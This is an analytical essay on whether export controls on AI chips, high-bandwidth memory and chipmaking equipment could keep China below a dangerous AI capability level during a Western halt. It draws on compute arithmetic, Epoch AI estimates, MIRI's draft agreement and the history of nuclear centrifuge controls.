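# Could Export Controls Alone Keep China Below Dangerous AI Capability?

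## The chip supply chain and what the export controls forbid

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the processors used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those processors. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important toolmakers outside the United States, have adopted rules of their own. Some people who want governments to halt the most dangerous AI development think these controls could help. If China cannot build such systems without foreign chips and tools, then the United States and the allies that hold the rest of the supply chain, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea (together, the controlling states), might keep China below the dangerous level whether or not it agrees to stop. How well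 this could work depends on the structure of the supply chain and on which parts of it the law covers.

### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia, a US company, sells the most AI chips. AMD, also American, is a smaller rival, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Their engineers design circuits with software that comes mostly from two US firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of the design stage at 85% and the Chinese share at 5%. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all outsource manufacturing.

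Chip manufacturing begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away or add new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of these, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. They cost about $200 million each, according to *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a guide by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

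Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs etching, deposition and inspection tools, which come largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms are also leading suppliers of materials, with Shin-Etsu and Sumco supplying wafers and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supplying light-sensitive coatings.

Advanced chips are most often made in Taiwan. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes about 90% of them, according to MacroPolo. It cuts each finished wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Some dies fail, and the share that work, called the yield, strongly affects what a chip costs and how many a factory can ship.

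High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The last factory step, packaging, joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Server makers then build the packages into machines, eight to a server or 72 to a rack in Nvidia's usual formats, and cloud companies connect thousands of these machines in a data centre.

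Advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM are the three bottlenecks in AI chip production, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. All three have been in short supply since 2023. The Washington think tank CNAS argued in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that by May 2026 chip production had become the binding limit on how fast anyone could add computing power. New factories take years to build. Because few suppliers serve these bottlenecks, neither China nor anyone else can expand capacity quickly with money alone.

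### Counting computing power

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge quantity of examples, and the usual measure of the work is the count of arithmetic operations. One operation is a FLOP. The total over a training run is the model's training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

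An Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts a system as large-scale from 10²³ FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A hundred H100s running at the same rate would reach that threshold in about a month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute behind the most notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010, which amounts to about a thousandfold increase every five years.

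Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. It uses 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, any of which can keep a chip well below its rated speed. This caution applies particularly to Huawei's chips, which recently overtook Nvidia's as the largest source of AI computing power in China, but only when measured by rated speed.

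### Four things a government can control

Under US export law, a company that wants to ship a listed item to China must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS almost always refuses applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but it may approve or refuse those under "case-by-case review". BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra restrictions wherever they buy.

The export controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving the United States, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and use mostly Korean memory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and warns that hosting a firm's headquarters or a factory is not enough by itself to give a government control. To reach foreign production, the US uses the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over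 certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, so this claim covers most of the supply chain.

Finished chips are the most obvious target. BIS sorts them by "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation; an H100 scores about 15,800. The first limits, in 2022, covered only chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, variants with slower links, until October 2023, when BIS began restricting fast chips regardless of link speed. Nvidia then sold China a much weaker chip, the H20, from February 2024 to April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, while such sales were legal, chips made for the Chinese market brought in around 15% of Nvidia's AI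 chip sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy by opening case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed, including Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024. A Chinese company that can make or obtain processor dies still needs HBM to go with them, and before the rule it could buy the stacks abroad. Chinese firms expected the rule, and in the last quarter of 2024 the share of world HBM supply that Epoch AI could not trace to the four big US designers rose to about 38%, which is consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling.

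Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what China can make for itself in later years. BIS called them central to its policy in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule that also introduced the HBM controls. They cover machines, some parts and software, and the technical help that US citizens and companies may give to Chinese factories. The December 2024 package alone added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, and put 140 names on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's notice to clients. The package did not include a ban on all immersion DUV machines, which IFP, a US think tank, has called for.

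The fourth target is remote use. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it neither owns nor keeps in China, for example by renting time in a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI noted that US rules still generally allowed this in April 2026. A November 2026 rule now requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipment.

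In 2022 and 2023, BIS justified these rules by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance, and it says it calibrated the controls to spare ordinary commercial supply chains. It did not write any of them to hold Chinese AI below a fixed level of capability, and a government with that aim would probably have written them differently.

### The main rules by date

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences to export advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for advanced chipmaking to China.
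- 23 July 2023: Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.
- 1 September 2023: The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's more capable immersion DUV machines.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip limits, adds equipment and extends the chip rules to more countries to prevent diversion; the chip part takes effect on 17 November.
- 4 April 2024: BIS corrects and clarifies the 2023 rules.
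- 7 September 2024: The Netherlands extends its licence requirement to two older immersion DUV models.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds HBM, more equipment and new foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May announces that it will not enforce it.
- January 2025: BIS tells contract manufacturers to presume that advanced chips from designers it has not approved are restricted AI chips.
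- 1 April 2025: The Netherlands adds measuring and inspection equipment.
- April 2025: The US government stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls that has moved "in fits and starts". The equipment rules have mostly grown stricter, while policy on finished chips has alternated between tightening and loosening.

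### Who has the computing power now

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on Chinese production. It can rely on customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as the Taipei journalist 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report on the findings. The American share of new capacity was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18%, so the average AI chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

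Epoch AI had also published a much lower number six months earlier. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. The April figure starts from chipmakers' sales and assigns the chips to owners, so it leaves out chips smuggled into China. The October figure is based on where chips end up, so it should include smuggled chips that leave a trace in trade records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025, and adding them would raise the April figure from 5% to around 8%. Epoch AI notes that the ownership data covers only Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so part of the remaining gap may come from other Chinese chipmakers.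 The October estimate's later date probably doesn't explain any of the gap, because China's share of ownership had been falling.

Neither number includes the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The October estimate counts a chip in Malaysia under Malaysia, and the April one counts it under its owner, even if only a Chinese developer uses it. National totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power a country has in any one place, which matters for a single large training run. One of the best-documented Chinese sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

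## The argument that a halt could leave China out

Most people who want to stop AI development at some level of capability want China to stop too. Scott Alexander looked at their demands in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and found that most want a mutual pause. PauseAI, about the most extreme group he could find, asks for a treaty that China would sign. Since the two governments distrust each other, such a treaty may never come. The chip supply chain suggests a way round the problem, and the argument for it goes like this:

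1. Dangerous AI takes a very large amount of computing power.
2. The controlling states hold the chips that supply this power and the machines that make the chips.
3. They can deny both to China.
4. China cannot replace what they deny it in time.
5. So China cannot build dangerous AI, and a halt does not need its consent.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are true in a strong form. Dangerous AI must keep needing a lot of computing power for as long as the halt lasts, even though researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. The controls must keep China from smuggling or renting chips, as well as from buying them openly. The plan also still needs the consent of America's allies, though not China's, and the allies would all have to keep their companies from selling to a very large customer.

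The vaguest part of the argument is the phrase "in time". In a race, export controls only have to delay China until someone else reaches dangerous AI capability. Nobody else is going to reach it during a halt, so the controls have to keep China below that level until the halt ends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that could take decades.

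### A lead and a ceiling

People who say that export controls "work" may mean that the controls keep China behind the United States (a lead) or that they keep China below some fixed level of capability (a ceiling). People often treat evidence of a lead as evidence of a ceiling, but a country that is two years behind will, at its present pace, reach today's frontier in two years.

A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose the largest American training run uses R times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one, and China's largest run grows by a factor of G each year. If the Americans stop, China draws level after

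years to catch up = log R ÷ log G

Astral Codex Ten put the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one, and equated that with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a similar result. If the same ratio holds for the largest training runs, and China's runs grow 4.1-fold a year, as those of the most notable models have since 2010, China catches up in 1.6 years. If tighter controls cut China's growth to a doubling each year, it catches up in 3.3 years, and at 50% growth a year it takes 5.7. Slower growth would delay China significantly, but China would still catch up unless its growth stopped altogether. That growth, G, has to include better methods as well as more chips, so China could keep advancing without adding any chips.

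A ceiling only has to outlast the halt, however, and how long it holds depends at least as much on how much computing power the dangerous level takes as on the American lead. If that level took a hundred times more computing power than the largest American run, China would need a thousandfold increase, which takes ten years at one doubling a year and about five at the faster rate. If the American runs were already just short of the dangerous level, China would need little longer than it takes to close the lead. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose low limits for their agreement.

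### Controls as a way to buy time

The best-known argument for export controls is that they help the United States keep a lead over China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made it in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. If the United States is two years ahead, he suggested, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. He thinks neither side would be free to slow down in an even race. One law could cover all the American companies, but he sees no similar authority over both the United States and China. He favors export controls because they preserve the lead by holding China back, whereas speeding up would use the time the United States wanted for caution.

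Amodei is one of the strongest supporters of export controls, but he does not think they could keep China below the ceiling during a halt, at least not one longer than a few years. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. He says in a footnote that withholding chips and chipmaking tools can delay China by no more than a few years, because after that it will build its own chips. He holds this view even though he calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

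He had given a longer figure to ChinaTalk, agreeing that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. The two estimates are compatible if they measure different things. China might need until 2035 or 2040 to match the best foreign chips but make enough inferior ones to train a dangerous system well before then, and a ceiling on its AI capability would fail at that earlier date. Amodei had little reason to dwell on this, since he expected the decisive period to come between 2026 and 2030 and called 10 to 15 years almost irrelevant. But those 10 to 15 years are crucial for a halt that might last decades.

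Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible. The longer lead would require the United States and its allies to act against smuggling, foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, gaps in the equipment rules and the copying of American models. In the paper's favourable scenario, American companies release much more capable models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

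That would be a success for a company that wants democracies to get there first and set the rules. A government that thought the 2028 systems should not exist at all would have to call it a failure that arrived a year or two late. Anthropic's reasons for expecting the lead to grow also depend on the leader's carrying on. More computing power allows more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the best models increasingly help to build the next ones. A halt would end this on the American side, while China could continue at a smaller scale. (Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that its policy would hold back.)

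A month later, Amodei widened the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Countries could join once they were prepared to meet its standards, and ideally all of them eventually would. Failing that, the members would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside. The members would have to keep developing AI to outcompete those regimes, although "contain" suggests a ceiling on the regimes' capability. Amodei allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher rules than the safety testing he now favours, but he does not specify those rules.

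Some analysts doubt that export controls can even slow Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls alone would largely fail to do so, and that smuggling was only part of the reason.

### Controls as part of a halt

People who want a halt mostly treat chip denial as a way to handle small countries, or as one tool among several. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and Abecassis work on its technical governance team. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and put large groups of chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about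 six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI makes an argument very like the one for leaving China out in a separate post on countries that refuse to join. The coalition would deny outsiders chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to its data centres. Outsiders' existing stock would shrink as chips wore out or became obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

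But China is a founding member of this coalition. According to the post, if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The post also calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

Almost every part of the scheme would be weaker if China stayed outside it. China's stock of chips need not shrink, because Huawei and others make new ones. MIRI concedes that outsiders could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power with better algorithms, but takes comfort that this would take a rogue state with few chips many years. China is better placed than such a state, having received about a tenth of the computing power added since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, and having some of the world's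 best AI researchers. Sanctions on an economy of China's size would hurt the countries imposing them, and seizing or disabling hardware in China, a nuclear-armed state, could start a war. MIRI seems aware of these problems, since it says it is vital for countries with very large numbers of advanced chips to join.

A related proposal would let excluded states gain access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 2022 controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for chips, and would build on them with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The embargo would be a means of getting China to accept the safeguards, and China could end it by doing so.

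American legislators have taken up a version of the same idea. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws against the dangers of AI. It would also restrict chip exports to countries without protective laws of their own. In September he and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a ban on superintelligence itself, though they had not yet released the full text, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has one sentence about the rest of the world. The United States would pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere.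 The summary does not rank these three measures or suggest that export controls could replace international agreements.

The summary also sets a fairly low threshold for superintelligence. Its definition covers any system that can match people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. The lower the threshold, the less computing power China would need to cross it, and the harder it would be to keep China below it.

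*America First*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, comes closest to saying plainly that China's consent is unnecessary, but its argument relies on copying and gives chips no role. It starts from the view that American companies advance the frontier while Chinese ones train on the outputs of American models and follow a few months behind. If so, slowing the public American models might slow everyone, with "No treaty required". Complete dependence would keep Chinese companies close to the level of the last model they could copy, while partial dependence would only slow them. The essay acknowledges that it is speculating, credits Chinese teams with important techniques of their own, and asks for a measurement of how much of each foreign release derives from American models. It also imagines American companies continuing to advance in private while they release less, which falls well short of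 a halt and would leave them with stronger models for a spy to steal.

### The nuclear comparison

Governments have tried for decades to stop dangerous nuclear technology from spreading, and MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue it anyway. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered crippling sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty, and foreign opponents repeatedly sabotaged its programme. Neither case gives much support to the idea that China could be kept below a ceiling on AI capability. Sanctions punished North Korea but didn't stop its weapons programme. In Iran's case MIRI stresses sabotage, which would be far more dangerous to attempt against China.

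A closer parallel is the attempt to control the equipment itself, in this case the gas centrifuges that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could catch. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty had managed without outside help. A plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the price at perhaps $20 million, in a passage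 quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

Some researchers doubt that home-grown centrifuges are the main problem. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, pointed out that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and turned to foreign suppliers, often illegally. Iran's programme began with blueprints and components from a foreign source and ran in secret for more than 15 years, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today. On this view, tighter enforcement could have achieved more than Kemp allows, although Iran did get its centrifuges.

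AI chips are a much better target for controls than centrifuges were. One of ASML's EUV machines costs about ten times as much as Kemp's whole plant, and a chip factory needs hundreds of other tools. No country, including the United States, makes the most advanced AI chips alone. A frontier training run also takes thousands of chips in a building whose power supply is hard to hide, whereas a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. So there is good reason to expect chip controls to delay China for longer than centrifuge controls delayed any country.

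How the centrifuge barrier fell is less reassuring. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the necessary engineering was state of the art in the 1950s, and that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. Enrichment methods improved too. In the passage that Milan quotes, the electricity needed falls from nearly three times Detroit's use to what one generator can supply. But a bomb needed no more uranium in 1985 than in 1955. A ceiling on AI has the same weakness, because it also concerns a fixed level of capability. As factories and algorithms improve, China could reach that level while remaining years behind the best chips and models.

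The one lasting barrier Kemp found was the inability to run a research and development programme at all. This seems to have stopped Libya and possibly Iraq, but it will not stop China.

He concluded that governments should work on the reasons states want the bomb, chiefly security threats and status. The treaty's record partly supports him. Almost every state had joined by the time Jenkins wrote, and he counted only nine members known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear work. All but two of them gave it up well short of a weapon. Jenkins attributed this mainly to the security that members gain from one another's restraint. A halt that left China out would not offer it that security in return for restraint. An embargo might even make China want its own chips more, although Amodei thinks China is determined to build them whatever anyone sells it.

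## How much computing power dangerous capability takes

Export controls limit chips, but people who want a halt are worried about what AI can do. Judging whether the controls could keep China below a dangerous level requires translating an ability into an amount of computing power, and nobody can do that with any precision. It is much easier to calculate how much training a given number of chips could do, by multiplying that number by the chips' peak speed, their utilization (the share of that speed they keep up) and the length of the run. At 40% utilization, one H100-equivalent contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

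### Three places to draw the line

The lowest plausible threshold for dangerous capability is expert-level hacking, meaning AI that can find and exploit flaws in important software about as well as the best human specialists. A higher threshold is AI that can do AI research unaided, and so build its own successors. The highest is superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define in their draft agreement as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

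Hacking is the only one of the three with a real model to measure against. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a limited set of partners access, for defensive security work, because the model's capabilities had jumped so far. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power.

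The guess can be checked roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A quarter of them, running for 100 days, would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP. A tenth would perform 4 × 10²⁶ and half would perform 2 × 10²⁷, and there is no public information about which share is right.

If Greenblatt's figure is about right, hacking at the level of Mythos takes at most 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of early 2026. It may take much less, since Anthropic was training a general model, not one specialised in hacking. Whether hacking at this level justifies a halt is a separate question. Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but didn't lead to a catastrophe when it launched. Anthropic later released Mythos 5, which scored modestly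 higher.

There is no comparable figure for AI research. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that the models of early 2026 sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. Those models were still far from doing the research unaided, which suggests that dangerous capability in AI research would take more computing power than the training runs of that time used. This evidence is weak, because developers can often get more out of a model by giving it better tools or more time to work, without a larger training run.

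Scher and colleagues want to stop before this line. They fear that AI doing its own research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. It could also find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for missing hardware. A FLOP ceiling would then be much less effective, because the computing power needed for any given ability would fall faster than before.

The computing power needed for superintelligence is the hardest to estimate, because there are no examples to extrapolate from. It may be vastly more than China has if superintelligence has to be produced in one enormous training run with present methods. But a country that already had AI capable of doing AI research unaided might get there through a series of smaller runs and better algorithms, on chips it already owned. Scher and colleagues also warn that approaches other than deep learning, the method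 behind all today's leading models, would probably take far less computing power. So even for people who mainly fear superintelligence, unaided AI research may be the most important threshold to consider when limiting chips.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Because of this uncertainty, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets its limits very low. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report a new run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval at the site before the run could start. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely.

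The agreement would also require any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

These limits are below what companies were already doing. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues don't think that models of this size were dangerous. They have several other reasons for stopping there:

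- Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and the cost of setting the limit too high could be extinction.
- The same amount of computing power buys more capability every year, so a limit needs room to spare.
- Once someone has trained a model that can do serious harm, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection.
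- A group of 16 H100s, used well, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so chips outside the inspected facilities would be of little use for a banned run.

The hardware limit is partly based on what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect any with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

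Export controls could not enforce limits like these without inspectors. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, and those chips would have cost roughly $9 million at the 2025 price. China has thousands of times as many, and DeepSeek has already exceeded the limit. If the dangerous level is near 10²⁴ FLOP, the plan to leave China out has already failed. The plan can work only if dangerous capability takes far more computing power than MIRI is willing to assume.

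### What one Chinese site could train

The best evidence about a single large Chinese site is for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which draws on satellite pictures, company statements and estimates of chip supply, estimates that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 in March and 41,000 in May.

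If Huawei used the whole site for one run, the sum would be:

81,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 280 times the limit in MIRI's draft, which Horinger would pass in under nine hours. It is also about 90 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The largest training run of 2025 with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Horinger could do a little over half that much computing in 100 days, or all of it in six months.

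| Training total (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Time at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under MIRI's draft | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban begins under MIRI's draft | 290 | 9 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 870 | 26 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 145,000 | 6 months |
| 10²⁷ | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos | 290,000 | 1 year |
| 10²⁸ | Ten times that guess | 2.9 million | 10 years |

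Companies seldom spend a year on a single training run. Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods. That reasoning is weaker for a country under an embargo, which has less reason to expect better chips soon. China would also not be in a race if the Americans had stopped. It might then accept spending a year at Horinger to train a model on the scale of Mythos.

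The figure of 2.8 × 10²⁶ is probably too high for the site as it stands. The 81,000 H100-equivalents are spread over three buildings in two separate zones, and a single run would have to keep them all synchronized. Forty per cent utilization is also optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, on Nvidia chips, when they estimated two Chinese companies' training spending in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At those rates, Horinger would perform between 1.0 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

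Huawei's chips may do even worse. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. In a study of Chinese AI job postings, its best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main training of large ones.

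However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. Poor software also seems a more temporary obstacle than a lack of chips, since Chinese engineers can improve it without importing anything.

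The figure could be too low because chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. A developer that could train in 8 bits might get up to twice the total from the same site.

Epoch AI expects another building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Horinger is still small by American standards. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

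### Why China cannot use all its chips at once

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, a third of China's total stock of AI chips, had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. That implies a total of about 2 million. Running for 100 days, the whole stock would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 14 times the estimate for Grok 4 and seven times Greenblatt's guess for Mythos.

The total is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which alone would put the whole stock anywhere between about 1.6 and 3 million. The total is also a year old and leaves out everything China has added in 2026, including most of Horinger.

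No one could put the whole stock into a single training run. The chips belong to many companies, which use them to serve customers as well as to train models, and none has many by American standards. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. The chips are also spread across distant data centres, but they have to exchange results constantly during training. Many are made by Nvidia and many by Huawei, and the two kinds need different software and run at different speeds.

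American companies don't pool all their computing power either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as all of China had. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models for customers. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total was only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the top five American developers together probably had less than half.

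Developers can pool chips from separate clusters to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. To train a model on the scale of Mythos, the Chinese government would need about a seventh of the country's 2025 chip stock for 100 days, or a twenty-fifth for a year. It has the power to requisition that much. Getting the chips to work together is mainly an engineering problem, and probably a hard one, but export controls don't directly affect it.

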